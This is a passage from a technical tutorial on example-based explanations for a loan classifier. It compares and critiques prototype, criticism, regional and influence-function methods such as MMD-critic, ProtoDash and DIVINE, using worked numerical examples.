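LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same case can give different weights. SP-LIME can magnify the difference. In the table of five explanations, B and C tie for first. If a second run gives C a stray weight of 0.01 on feature 1, C's gain rises from 3.41 to 4.42 and SP-LIME picks it first. It picks E next, and the score then counts every feature as covered, so adding A, the only case in which feature 1 really matters, would not raise the score.

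Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, because samples far from the case being explained count for less, but they leave how many samples it needs to future work. Later authors are less confident. Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Equi-explanation Maps*, note that LIME's result depends heavily on how densely and how far from the case it samples, and that dense sampling is hardly practical with many features. Seppäläinen and colleagues cite several papers devoted to making LIME more stable.

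Their own work suggests a partial answer to the problem that, when many explanations fit the same case about equally well, two runs can select different ones and still predict the classifier's decisions equally well. They measured instability, which they define as the loss of a case's explanation on that case's five nearest neighbours, and found that small sets did about as well as the full set. This shows that the chosen explanations carry over to similar cases, but not that a second run would choose the same ones. That matters to a reviewer who wants reasons, because the explanation from one run might cite an applicant's income and the next the size of the loan, and the two could predict equally well if they usually rise together.

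Other methods reduce the randomness at its source. The one Plumb and colleagues propose, MAPLE, creates no altered copies. It fits each local explanation to real training cases, weighted by how often they share a leaf of a random forest with the case in question. A bank that prefers LIME can run it several times with different random seeds, average the weights and set the smallest to zero before it selects anything. It should then repeat the selection to see whether the same reasons come up. (Stability tests for example sets in general come later.)

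### Questions about whole regions

The reviewer may also ask how the classifier treats applicants under 30, or how its predictions change as debt rises. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that people cannot answer such questions from representative instances. Their example is a doctor who wants to know how a model chooses between treatments for patients with different smoking and exercise habits. A doctor who sees explanations for four patients still has to guess how the model treats patients whose habits fall between theirs.

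Under the loan rule, an applicant whose debt payments are 10% of income is so far below the 40% limit that small changes in debt make no difference. A local explanation may therefore give debt no weight at all, even though the rule depends on it. Plumb and colleagues criticize SP-LIME because, however varied its chosen explanations are, each was fitted without information about sudden jumps like the one at the 40% limit. They add that it is hard to tell which of the chosen explanations applies to a new case. Gao, Wang and colleagues raise the same difficulty in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, and point out that the selection does not ensure that the chosen explanations are accurate across all inputs.

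MAPLE keeps the examples and adds a rule for using them. Each explanation comes with the training cases that shaped it, so the bank can check which explanation's training cases a new applicant most resembles. If nearly all of those training cases lie on one side of the applicant, the model's behaviour probably changes abruptly on the other side.

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, E-Map, uses regions instead of examples. It starts with a box that spans the full range of every feature and computes a local explanation at each corner. If the explanations differ too much, it splits the box in two along the feature that makes the most difference, then repeats this for each half. Finally, it merges boxes with similar explanations. For a heart-disease classifier with three features, one region covered patients aged 29 to 44 with cholesterol between 285 and 364, where cholesterol had 68% of the weight.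 In another region, which covered patients aged 63 to 77 with lower cholesterol, age had 45% of the weight and cholesterol had 20%.

When E-Map used four regions and SP-LIME used four examples, E-Map's explanations agreed with the classifier on 86% of test points for heart disease and 88% for diabetes. SP-LIME's agreed on 49% and 56%, about as often as random guessing would. But the test used points drawn evenly from the whole range of each feature, including combinations that few real patients have. It therefore measured how well the explanations cover the space of possible feature values, which E-Map is designed to do. SP-LIME might do better on ordinary patients.

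Regions are also harder to read. E-Map scored about 80% lower than SP-LIME on the paper's own measure, which falls as an explanation contains more numbers. In a study with ten students, which compared E-Map with a set of if-then rules rather than with SP-LIME, seven found E-Map more informative but only three found it easier to understand. The students were better at naming a region's important features with E-Map, but slightly better at predicting single decisions with the rules. E-Map also becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because a box with 24 features has nearly 17 million corners.

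Gao and colleagues' method, GIME, divides the cases into a fixed number of groups and learns an explanation for each group and a short description of who belongs to it. It alternates between adjusting the groups and adjusting the explanations, fitting each to the other. For a model that predicts cars' fuel economy, it produced four groups, including American cars with many cylinders and Japanese cars with small engines. On three collections of text, GIME's explanations agreed with the model on 77% to 81% of altered test cases, compared with 66% to 67% for LIME explanations chosen by SP-LIME's method. It also had lower errors on three sets of tabular data.

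There is much less evidence from people. Five people used each set of explanations to predict the model's output on five new cases. For film reviews, they were right 84% of the time with GIME and 76% with the next best method, a difference of two answers in 25. Again, the comparison did not include SP-LIME.

As Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge, ExplainReduce does not solve the problem of regions, because the cases that share an explanation may be scattered across the pool. To check for this, the bank can list the range of incomes, debts and job lengths among the applicants that each displayed explanation fits, then count how many other applicants within those ranges the explanation gets wrong. If an explanation fits 900 of the 1,000 applicants in its ranges, the reviewer can use it to answer questions about that group. If it fits only 500, she should treat it as an account of individual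 applicants and run the classifier on altered applications to learn the rest.

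## Choosing typical cases and adding exceptions

SP-LIME and ExplainReduce can give the reviewer a good explanation for an applicant who resembles hardly anyone else. Prototype methods select applications that resemble many others, and some then add a few that the typical ones represent badly. The early prototype methods summarised datasets, so the bank has to adapt them to explain its classifier.

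### Covering one class and avoiding the others

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, draw a circle of fixed radius around each prototype, which covers every case inside it. They want the circles for each class to cover as many of its own members as possible and as few members of other classes as possible, using few prototypes. Their method therefore minimises the sum of three quantities:

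- the number of cases that no prototype of their own class covers
- the number of times a prototype covers a case from another class
- λ times the number of prototypes

They usually set λ to one divided by the size of the pool, so the number of prototypes matters only for breaking ties. They prefer a greedy algorithm. The gain of a prototype is the number of cases it newly covers in its own class, minus the number it covers in other classes, minus λ. The algorithm stops when no remaining prototype has a gain above zero.

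Take the six applications at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30 again, with a radius of 1.5. Suppose the classifier refuses the application at 2 and approves the other five.

| Candidate | Own class newly covered | Other class covered | Gain before subtracting λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as an approval | 2 | 0 | **2** |
| 1, as an approval | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, as a refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, as an approval | 2 | 0 | **2** |
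| 30, as an approval | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm picks 0, then 10 (which ties with 11), then 30. It skips point 1, the most typical application in the pool, because its circle contains a refusal. The refusal at 2 gets no prototype because a circle around it would also cover the approval at 1. The reviewer would see three approvals and not know that the classifier refuses someone in the middle of the largest group.

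Bien and Tibshirani tried the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. The first prototype was a 1 that covered 986 images of ones and four of other digits. Because every circle has the same radius, varied classes need more prototypes. The version that classified new images best kept seven of the 1,005 ones as prototypes, but 493 of the 1,194 zeros. With k-medoids, the user must choose how many prototypes each class gets.

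That version had a test error of 2.49%, compared with 3.09% when every training image served as a prototype. But it used 3,372 prototypes, and after the first 458, each one covered only itself. Setting λ above 1 would have ruled out those later prototypes. A radius tuned for accuracy can therefore produce more examples than a person can read. The bank should widen the radius until about ten prototypes cover most of the pool.

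### Where the prototypes misrepresent the pool

The refusal at 2 is the kind of case Kim, Khanna and Koyejo had in mind when they argued that prototypes alone are rarely enough. Their method, MMD-critic, first chooses prototypes and then criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent badly.

It chooses k prototypes from a pool of n cases by maximising relevancy minus redundancy, the two terms of MMD that depend on the chosen set. In the six-point pool, {1, 10} is again one of the best pairs of prototypes.

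The algorithm is greedy, but its guarantee requires a very narrow kernel. According to Jitkrittum, the proof holds if the similarity between any two different cases is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a case's similarity to itself. That limit is 1/273 for six cases and about 1/125,000,000,000 for 5,000. With a Gaussian kernel, the limit for 5,000 cases would require every pair of applications to be at least seven kernel widths apart, so almost none would count as similar. Greedy selection may still work well with a wider kernel, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the bank cannot rely on the proof in that case.

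To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares a case's average similarity to the pool with its average similarity to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵥ s(x, v) − (1/k) Σₐ s(x, a)

A positive value means the prototypes under-represent cases like x, and a negative value means they over-represent them. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, had already used this function to find where a statistical model misrepresents its data. MMD-critic uses the prototypes in place of the statistical model.

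With prototypes at 1 and 10, and similarity falling to 0 over a distance of 5 as before, the values are:

| Application | Average similarity to the pool | Average similarity to the prototypes | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 1 (prototype) | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 10 (prototype) | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.00 | **0.17** |

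MMD-critic looks for the set C of criticisms, none of them prototypes, with the largest value of

Σ |f(c)| + log det(s(c, c′))

where c and c′ stand for cases in C. The first criticism is 30, as one would hope. The log-determinant keeps the criticisms from repeating one another. If the pool also contained an application at 31, then 30 and 31 would both have a witness value of 0.26, the highest of any case. Choosing both would score 0.51 − 1.02 = −0.51, because the logarithm of their determinant (0.36) is −1.02. Choosing 30 and 11 scores 0.40, so the algorithm takes that pair instead.

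But 11 is nearly identical to the prototype at 10, and nothing about it is exceptional. It qualifies as an exception because the formula ignores the sign of f. The applications at 10 and 11 make up a third of the original pool, and half of the prototypes come from that group. Listing 11 under "exceptions" would lead a reviewer to look for something odd about it.

The problem gets worse as the pool grows. If each of the five ordinary points represented ten applications and the point at 30 still represented one, the witness value at 30 would fall to 0.02, while the nine unchosen applications at 10 would each have −0.15. The first criticism would then be a copy of a prototype, so in a large pool the criticism step may fail to find the outliers. One of the paper's reviewers said the step looked like a way of selecting outliers and that the paper did not compare it with any existing outlier-selection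 method.

The bank can ignore negative values, which leaves only under-represented cases. This would help it find a missed group, such as the 250 self-employed applicants, but would help little in finding the single application with no income filled in, whose witness value in a pool of 5,000 could be as low as 1/5,000. To find that application, the bank should list the applications with no similarity to any prototype and check what the classifier did with each.

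### Weighted prototypes

Part of the difficulty is that MMD-critic treats every prototype as equally important, so two prototypes cannot represent a group of three and a group of two in the right proportions. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype a weight, w, that cannot be negative. Their method looks for the prototypes and weights with the largest value of

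Σ wₐ m(a) − ½ Σ wₐ w_b s(a, b)

where m(a) is the average similarity of prototype a to the pool. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Add the case with the largest value of m(x) − Σ wₐ s(x, a).
2. Recalculate all the weights.

The first step uses the witness function with weights in place of the equal shares. So a case that the current prototypes under-represent becomes the next prototype instead of a criticism.

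On the six points, ProtoDash picks 1, 10 and 30, in that order, with weights of 0.43, 0.30 and 0.17. These are 48%, 33% and 19% of the total weight, close to the groups' shares of the pool (50%, 33% and 17%). The sets {1, 10, 30} and {0, 2, 10} tie under unweighted MMD, but with weights the first scores 0.153 and the second 0.145.

The weights make the score only weakly submodular, meaning that several examples together can add more than the sum of their separate gains, but only up to a limit. The submodularity ratio, γ, measures how far the score departs from submodularity. ProtoGreedy, a slower version of ProtoDash, calculates the full gain of every candidate and is guaranteed at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score. ProtoDash's guarantee is 1 − e^(−3cγ/4C), where c and C describe how strongly the score curves as the weights change. If γ and c/C were both one half, the guarantees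 would be 39% and 17%. Near-duplicates in the pool make c small, which weakens the guarantees further, but the guarantees hold for any positive definite kernel, including wide ones. In the paper's experiments, ProtoDash did almost as well as ProtoGreedy and ran much faster.

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one collection to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used this to choose the regular customers of a retailer who best represented members of its loyalty programme. Of the 100 with the largest weights, 83 joined the programme the following year. Only 9,878 of the retailer's tens of millions of regular customers had joined the year before, so the weights clearly helped predict who would join. The bank could likewise pick held-out applications, whose outcomes it knows, to represent incoming ones.

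Gurumoorthy and colleagues suggest treating the prototypes with the smallest weights, or the cases furthest from all the prototypes, as criticisms. One advantage is that this puts typical and unusual cases on one scale. But a small weight can also mean that a prototype nearly duplicates another, so the bank should check for this before calling the prototype an exception.

### From the applicants to the classifier

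Bien and Tibshirani used the recorded class of each training case, while MMD-critic and ProtoDash don't need classes. Run this way, all three methods describe the bank's applicants. To make them describe the classifier, the bank has to change the labels and the measure of similarity.

The labels should be the classifier's decisions. Suppose staff had approved all six applications in the small pool, including the one at 2 that the classifier refuses. With the staff's decisions as labels, Bien and Tibshirani's method would pick 1, 10 and 30, and the set would not depend on the classifier. With the classifier's decisions, it picks 0, 10 and 30 and leaves 2 uncovered, so the bank knows to look there for an exception. For MMD-critic and ProtoDash, the bank can select examples separately from the predicted approvals and the predicted refusals.

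The similarities should come from the model's own representation, such as a hidden layer or the leaves of a tree ensemble. Otherwise Ana and Ben will still look alike even though the classifier refuses them for different reasons. Two recent methods make both changes.

*GnnXemplar* explains models that classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. For each node, it finds the k nearest neighbours in the model's hidden layer that have the same predicted class. A node represents all the nodes that have it among their k nearest neighbours. The method then greedily selects a set of nodes to represent as many training nodes as possible. This set is guaranteed to represent at least 63% as many as the best set of the same size.

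If the six points all had the same predicted class and k were 1, the method would pick 1, which represents 0 and 2, and 11, which represents 10 and 30. An outlier like 30 is not the nearest neighbour of any other point, so picking it would not help represent the others. The method still counts 30 as represented by 11, even though they are 19 apart. The share of cases represented can therefore be high even when some of those cases resemble none of the examples.

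Comparing every pair of nodes would take too long in a large network, so the method can use a random sample to estimate how many nodes each one represents. A sample of about 3,000 is enough to estimate the share of nodes that a given node represents to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however large the network is.

A language model then turns each chosen node into a written rule. It receives summaries of some nodes that the chosen node represents and some that it does not, writes a short program to tell them apart, and revises the program based on its mistakes. The explanation of a class consists of all its rules, and a node fits the explanation if it satisfies any of them.

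The rules agreed with the model on 78% to 93% of test nodes across eight networks, which had between 300 and 169,343 nodes. The three baselines were designed to classify whole small graphs, so the researchers adapted them by treating each node's surroundings as a graph. The best baseline reached 50% to 56% on five networks, and none produced a usable result on the other three. Because these were weak baselines, a more useful comparison is with the same method using random nodes instead of the chosen ones. Agreement was noticeably lower with random nodes, which suggests that the selection matters.

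Using the model's predicted labels can expose mistakes that an explanation built from the recorded labels would hide. In Questions, a network of active and inactive users, inactive users mostly have links to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for inactive users described links to other inactive users. The rule matched the model's predictions, because the model had labelled even the active neighbours of inactive users as inactive.

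In a user study, 60 participants each compared five written explanations, each with a drawing of the same part of the network, and preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. The study did not test whether participants understood the model better or whether the chosen nodes helped more than random ones.

Karolczak and Stefanowski bring the reasons for each decision into the choice of prototypes. *Alike Parts* starts from k-medoids with tree-leaf distance in a random forest. The method adds a term for feature importance and minimises

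Σᵥ minₐ [d(v, a) + β × F(v, a)]

The version of F that worked best with one of the paper's selection algorithms multiplies each feature's importance for the case by its importance for the prototype, then adds up the products. The aim is to choose prototypes that show a wider variety of important features.

As printed, though, the formula penalises a prototype for sharing important features with the cases it represents. Suppose debt has 90% of the importance for Ana, 100% for Clara and 10% for Ben, and time in job has the rest. F is then 0.90 for Ana and Clara, and 0.18 for Ana and Ben. In the example with 100 trees, the leaf distance from Ana is 0 for Clara and 0.8 for Ben. At β = 0.5, Clara is the better prototype for Ana because she has the lower score (0.45 against 0.89). At β = 2.5, which the paper also tries, Ben is better (1.25 against 2.25), although he was refused for a different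 reason. A bank that wants Ana matched with Clara should use a small β or check the pairs the method produces.

Karolczak and Stefanowski tested the idea on six datasets with 7 to 31 features, using three selection algorithms and two ways of calculating importance. They gave each test case the label of its nearest prototype and measured how often that label matched the forest's prediction. Adding the new term raised agreement in 15 of the 36 comparisons, lowered it in 15 and left it unchanged in six. The largest gain was about 8 percentage points and the largest loss about 18.

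The paper reports a positive trend that is not significant at the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.068). Taking the better of the two importance measures each time gives ten gains, four losses and four ties, but the new term then gets two attempts at each comparison while the method without it gets one. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement on the test data, which tends to inflate the results. The prototypes matched the forest significantly better than three simple models trained to imitate it (naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree), but this supports using prototypes in general rather than adding the new term.

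The other half of the method highlights the important features that a case shares with its nearest prototype, and this may be more useful to the reviewer. For one apple in a dataset on fruit quality, it highlights size, sweetness and ripeness out of seven features. In an example from a diabetes dataset, a case and its prototype shared only glucose under the original selection, but also shared age and family history under the new one. Karolczak and Stefanowski have not yet tested whether the highlighting helps people.

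### Whether criticisms help people

The case for showing exceptions rests largely on a pilot study by Kim and colleagues with four participants (a slide by one of them, which Jitkrittum reproduces, gives three). For each question, participants saw images from six related groups, such as kinds of fox, and decided which group a new image belonged to. Each participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, and saw all four kinds of display.

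| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | **1.04** |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants did best when they saw criticisms along with prototypes, though they took longer than with prototypes alone. But if the scored questions were divided evenly among the displays, each display received about 18 answers, and the advantage of adding criticisms was about two correct answers. Another reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well.

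In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) ran a larger test of the same kind with crowd workers. Each worker saw six photographs from each of six classes and assigned a new photograph to one of the classes. The six photographs for a class were either all prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms.

The study compared MMD-critic with two methods that use the image classifier directly. One chose images that the classifier labelled with high confidence as prototypes and those it labelled with low confidence as criticisms. The other used adversarial steps, tiny changes to an image's pixels that push the classifier towards a mistake. It chose images that the classifier still classified correctly after ten steps as prototypes and those it misclassified after one step as criticisms.

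| Selection method | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial steps | 55.0% | **57.1%** | +2.0 |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% | −2.5 |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% | −3.1 |

Workers who saw random images scored 49.8%, while guessing would give about 17%. Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms always helped, but in their table, scores rose with one method and fell with the other two.

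None of the changes is large enough to rule out chance. The 1,600 valid answers average about 230 per condition. The paper gives a spread of about 3.2 points for each score, which matches the standard error for that many answers. The standard error of a difference between two scores is then about 4.6 points. Even the largest gap in the table, 7.7 points between the best and worst scores, is less than twice that. So the study does not show whether criticisms help or harm, and the adversarial method's lead is also uncertain.

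Both studies asked people which group an image really belonged to. Neither asked them to predict a model's output, a task for which criticisms may be more useful. Stock and Cisse found an example when they used adversarial steps to examine how a classifier recognised basketball. About 53% of the training images for this class showed at least one Black person and 55% at least one white person. These figures were 78% and 44% among the prototypes, and about 20% and 90% among the criticisms.

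The contrast suggested that the classifier had learned to associate basketball with Black players. Stock and Cisse checked this with pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in the players' skin colour. The classifier labelled the pictures of Black people as basketball and the others as something else. The paper shows only a few pairs, which the researchers chose by hand. Still, the prototypes alone could have looked like a harmless summary of the sport, and comparing them with the criticisms gave the researchers a specific hypothesis to test.

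### Labelling the exceptions

Stock and Cisse do not mention telling workers which images were criticisms. Some scores may have fallen because the workers took all six images for typical members of the class. A reviewer who sees ten applications, two of them exceptions, could make the same mistake and conclude that a fifth of the bank's applicants are like those two.

The bank should therefore put the exceptions on a separate page, after the typical cases, and say how common each one is. It could follow Bien and Tibshirani's display of digits, which shows above each prototype how many images it newly covers in its own class and, in parentheses, how many it covers in other classes. The first count leaves out images that earlier prototypes already cover, so later prototypes look rarer than they are. The bank can avoid this by counting each application under its closest example.

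"Exception" is also too vague a label, because the reviewer should respond differently to a small group, a lone case and a surprising decision. The labels below use invented numbers:

| Kind of case | Suggested label |
|---|---|
| Typical | Stands for 1,400 applications. The classifier refused 1,330 of them. |
| Small group | Stands for 250 self-employed applicants, 5% of the pool. The classifier refused 90 of them. |
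| Surprising decision | Refused, although the classifier approved 39 of the 40 most similar applications. |
| Lone case | The only one of its kind in 5,000. Approved with no income filled in. |

The self-employed applicants belong among the typical cases. A case with a mistyped income should not be listed as either a typical case or an exception unless it exposes a fault in the classifier. The bank can report how many such errors it removed.

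A surprising decision is easiest to understand next to the nearest typical case. For the refused application at 2, that is the approved one at 0. Highlighting the features they share, as *Alike Parts* does, would show why the two seem comparable, but the reviewer also needs to see which feature led to the refusal. To find it, the bank can change one feature of the refused application at a time to match the approved one and rerun the classifier, though sometimes only a combination of changes will reverse the decision.

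There is no good evidence on how many of the ten examples should be exceptions. Half, as in Stock and Cisse's study, is probably too many for a reviewer who doesn't yet know what the classifier normally does. The bank could start with eight typical cases and two exceptions, then ask the reviewer how often she thinks each kind occurs. If she greatly overestimates how often exceptions occur, the labels don't make clear enough that they are rare.

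## Choosing the training examples that shaped the model

Typical cases and exceptions show the reviewer what the classifier does, but not which training examples it learned this from. Suppose a loan officer once refused nearly every self-employed applicant, and the classifier learned to do the same from his decisions. To find the cause, the reviewer would need to see some of those decisions. Influence scores, which estimate how the classifier would change if the bank removed a training example, can help the bank find them. However, the ten examples with the highest scores rarely make a good set.

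### Measuring influence

The influence of a training example z on a case t is the change in the loss on t when the bank removes z and retrains the model:

influence(z, t) = L(t, θ₋z) − L(t, θ)

Here L is the loss, θ the parameters trained on all the data, and θ₋z the parameters trained without z. The value is positive when the model does worse on t without z, so z was helping, and negative when z was hurting.

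Retraining a model 5,000 times is usually too slow, so researchers estimate the change instead:

influence(z, t) ≈ (1/n) g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

There are n training examples, and g is the gradient of the loss for one case. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. The gradient for z gives the direction in which z pulls the parameters, and H⁻¹ converts that pull into a shift. The gradient for t then converts the shift into a change in the loss on t. Koh and Liang brought this estimate from statistics into machine learning in 2017.

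A very simple model shows how it works. The model learns the average of its training values and predicts that average for every case. If the training values are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30, it always predicts 9. The loss is half the squared error, so a new case with a true value of 11 has a loss of 2. The table shows what happens when the bank removes each training value:

| Value removed | New average | Change in loss on the new case | Estimated change | Rise in total loss on all six values |
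|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | −1.98 | −3.00 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 10.6 | −1.92 | −2.67 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 10.4 | −1.82 | −2.33 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 8.6 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 4.8 | **17.22** | **7.00** | **52.9** |

The estimate ranks the six values correctly by size, but gives less than half the true effect of removing 30. It can be less reliable for neural networks, because its derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice.

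### Why odd cases reach the top

The most influential training example for the new case is the outlier, 30, which raises the average towards 11. The training example with the same value as the new case ranks fifth out of six. The estimated influence of a training value x on a case with true value v is (9 − v)(9 − x)/6, so 30 has the largest effect on every case that the model gets wrong.

The same thing happens in a classifier. In logistic regression, a case's gradient is its features multiplied by the classifier's error, so it can be long because of an extreme feature, such as a mistyped income of nine billion, or a large error, such as one caused by a wrong label. If the classifier gives an application a 95% chance of refusal and the recorded label is "refused", the error is 0.05. If a clerk recorded "approved" by mistake, the error is 0.95 and the gradient is 19 times as long.

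*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) observes that mislabelled and ambiguous training examples tend to appear in explanations of almost any prediction, because they strongly affect where the decision boundary lies. A reviewer who asked about several applicants might therefore see the same few of these examples each time.

Near-duplicates rank close together because similar examples have similar gradients, which give them similar scores. In the last column of the table, the most influential value is 30, followed by 0, 1 and 2. A reviewer with time for three examples would see 30, 0 and 1, but nothing from the group at 10 and 11.

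### Dividing by the overall effect

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) proposed a correction for outliers that strongly influence the model as a whole. The correction divides a training example's influence on one case by the example's overall effect on the model, so an example ranks highly only if much of its effect falls on that case.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and only the first matters for the refusal of Ana's application. Removing a training application with a mistyped income would shift the first parameter by 3 and the second by 20. Removing an ordinary refusal for high debt would shift them by 0.8 and 0.2. Plain influence ranks the mistyped application first, by 3 to 0.8. Dividing each influence by the example's overall shift, about 20.2 for the mistyped application and 0.82 for the ordinary refusal, gives scores of 0.15 and 0.97, so the ordinary refusal ranks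 first.

Barshan and colleagues found that plain influence tended to select atypical or misclassified examples with little connection to the case being explained, while their method selected more specific ones. They believe users would find these more intuitive but left a large user study to others. They also note that someone whose data contain spurious records may want to see the examples from both methods.

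Nematov and colleagues tested how many relevant training examples the correction can leave out. They planted labelling rules in the text messages used to train a spam classifier. For one rule, they added 110 messages in French, 88 labelled spam and 22 labelled legitimate. They then explained predictions on new messages that fitted the rule, and checked how many of the chosen training examples fitted it too. Across three such rules, 52% to 93% of the supporting examples chosen by plain influence fitted the rule, compared with 22% to 59% of those chosen by RelatIF. For examples that opposed the prediction, the ranges were 74% to 91% for plain influence and 10% to 25% for RelatIF. RelatIF had treated the messages that revealed the rule as outliers because they had high losses.

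AIDE, a method proposed by Nematov and colleagues, keeps such examples if they resemble the case in question. It first discards all but the most influential examples, then selects greedily from the remainder using a weighted sum of influence, similarity to the case and diversity. Between 80% and 99% of the examples it chose fitted the rules, though the researchers had tuned the weights by trial and error.

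AIDE also sorts the examples into four groups. For Ana's refusal, these would be:

- past refusals that pushed the classifier towards refusing her
- past approvals that did the same by contrast
- past approvals that pushed it towards approving her
- past refusals that did so by contrast

In one test of AIDE, the classifier mistook a fish for a dog, and people appeared in every example in two of AIDE's groups. This suggested that the classifier associated people with dogs, and the researchers then found other misclassified photographs that showed people with fish. In a user study, most of the 33 participants said that AIDE's explanations helped them understand the predictions, but the study did not test their understanding or compare AIDE with another method.

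### Adding diversity to influence

Because RelatIF scores each example separately, it can still select near-duplicates. DIVINE, by Bhatt and colleagues, scores the set as a whole, maximising the examples' total influence plus γ times a diversity term, which can be facility location, MMD or a penalty for redundancy. It can explain one prediction or a whole model, depending on which quantity's change the influence scores measure.

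The redundancy penalty is

R(S) = κ − Σ s(a, b)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of chosen examples, including each paired with itself, and κ is the same sum over the whole pool.

On artificial data with two large groups and a small third one, each diversity term had a weakness. With facility location, DIVINE selected some central points but also three that were close together, probably because a near-duplicate keeps its full influence even when it adds no coverage. With MMD, it avoided repetition but missed the small group. Bhatt and colleagues use the redundancy penalty in most of their experiments. They acknowledge that if the influential examples are outliers, DIVINE will select a diverse set of outliers.

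The paper suggests two ways of setting γ, the weight on diversity. The first is to decide how much influence to give up, for example 10%, and find the weight that reduces influence by that much. The second is to try weights from 0.0001 to 100,000 and keep the one that gives the largest average distance between the examples. On the artificial data with five examples, the two methods gave weights of 161 and 434 respectively for the redundancy penalty, but 0.526 and 0.628 for facility location, so a weight that suits one diversity term won't suit the other. The first method is safer for the reviewer because the second favours outliers by rewarding distance between examples.

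#### The law-school records

Bhatt and colleagues applied DIVINE to the records of about 22,000 law students. A model used each student's sex, college grades and score on the LSAT, the law-school admission test, to predict whether the student would pass the first year. They measured unfairness as the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women, and looked for the training records that increased this difference most.

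The eight most influential records all belonged to students who had passed despite low LSAT scores (14 to 26 out of 48), and seven of the eight were men. DIVINE kept three students of this kind and added five women who had failed despite high grades and mostly high scores. The first list omits this second group, which also contributed to the unfairness. But DIVINE's selection is still repetitive, with five similar women among eight records, and it doesn't show how common either group is.

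The top eight also represented the rest of the ranking poorly. When the researchers removed the top 5% of records by influence on unfairness, 80% of the removed records belonged to women. With DIVINE, women's share was 50%, close to the 45% in the training data.

Even a longer list of influential examples can cover little of the variety in the training data. Bhatt and colleagues trained a classifier on 13,007 images of handwritten digits to tell 1 from 7, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They then trained new classifiers on 100 images each. Training on the 100 most influential images gave 48.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Images selected with DIVINE gave 48.8% with facility location, 65.0% with MMD and 99.4% with the redundancy penalty. They give no figure for 100 random images, which would probably do well on such an easy task.

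#### The greedy guarantee

Bhatt and colleagues select the examples greedily and cite the 63% guarantee, because their objective is submodular. But the guarantee also requires a score that never falls when the set grows. With the redundancy penalty, adding an example e to a set S changes the score by

I(e) − γ [1 + 2 Σ s(e, a)]

where I(e) is the influence of e and the sum runs over the examples already in S. The change is negative whenever the penalty exceeds the influence. The objective is therefore monotone only if every example has enough influence to outweigh the penalty, even when it joins a set full of similar examples.

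The six training values show that this can fail just when the penalty is useful. If the last column of the table gives the influence scores and similarity falls to 0 over a distance of 5, as before, the first two picks are 30 and 0. The third is 1 if γ is below 4.5 and 11 if γ is above it, so the bank needs γ above 4.5 to get an example from each group. At γ = 5, adding 11 changes the score by 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. Greedy selection finds a sensible set here, but the guarantee does not cover it.

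Even a valid percentage would be uninformative because of the constant κ, which is 12 for these six values. At γ = 5, the set {30, 0, 11} scores 108.1 and the more repetitive {30, 0, 1} scores 107.3. The guarantee does hold for facility location if all the influence scores are positive, because both parts of the score can then only grow as examples are added.

### What people learned from diverse influential examples

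Bhatt and colleagues report two user studies, each with 20 people. In the first, participants saw ten pictures of clothing chosen by DIVINE and ten chosen by influence alone, and rated how trustworthy the resulting model seemed from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.1 for DIVINE's pictures and 2.6 for the others, although the paper's appendix indicates that only ten people gave these ratings.

Both sets of pictures came from the same classifier, so it was equally trustworthy in both cases. The study shows that people trust a model more when they see a varied set, which is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, the better explanation rightly reduced trust. A bank that wanted approval for a bad classifier could gain the reviewer's trust by showing them a varied set.

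The second study tested understanding. Participants saw points on a grid, coloured by a model's predictions, and drew the line that they thought separated the two classes. Ten people saw five points at a time and the other ten saw ten. Bhatt and colleagues compared each line with the model's true boundary using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two match in direction and −1 when they are opposite. The table gives the mean and, in brackets, the standard deviation:

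| Points shown | DIVINE | Influence alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | **0.91** (0.25) | 0.59 (0.78) | 0.48 (0.81) |
| Ten | **0.99** (0.00) | 0.39 (0.88) | 0.33 (0.70) |

DIVINE did clearly better than choosing points by influence alone. The most influential points were crowded into one area, so they gave little help in placing a line across the whole grid. The large standard deviations suggest that most people who saw these points drew nearly the right line, while a few drew lines that were far off.

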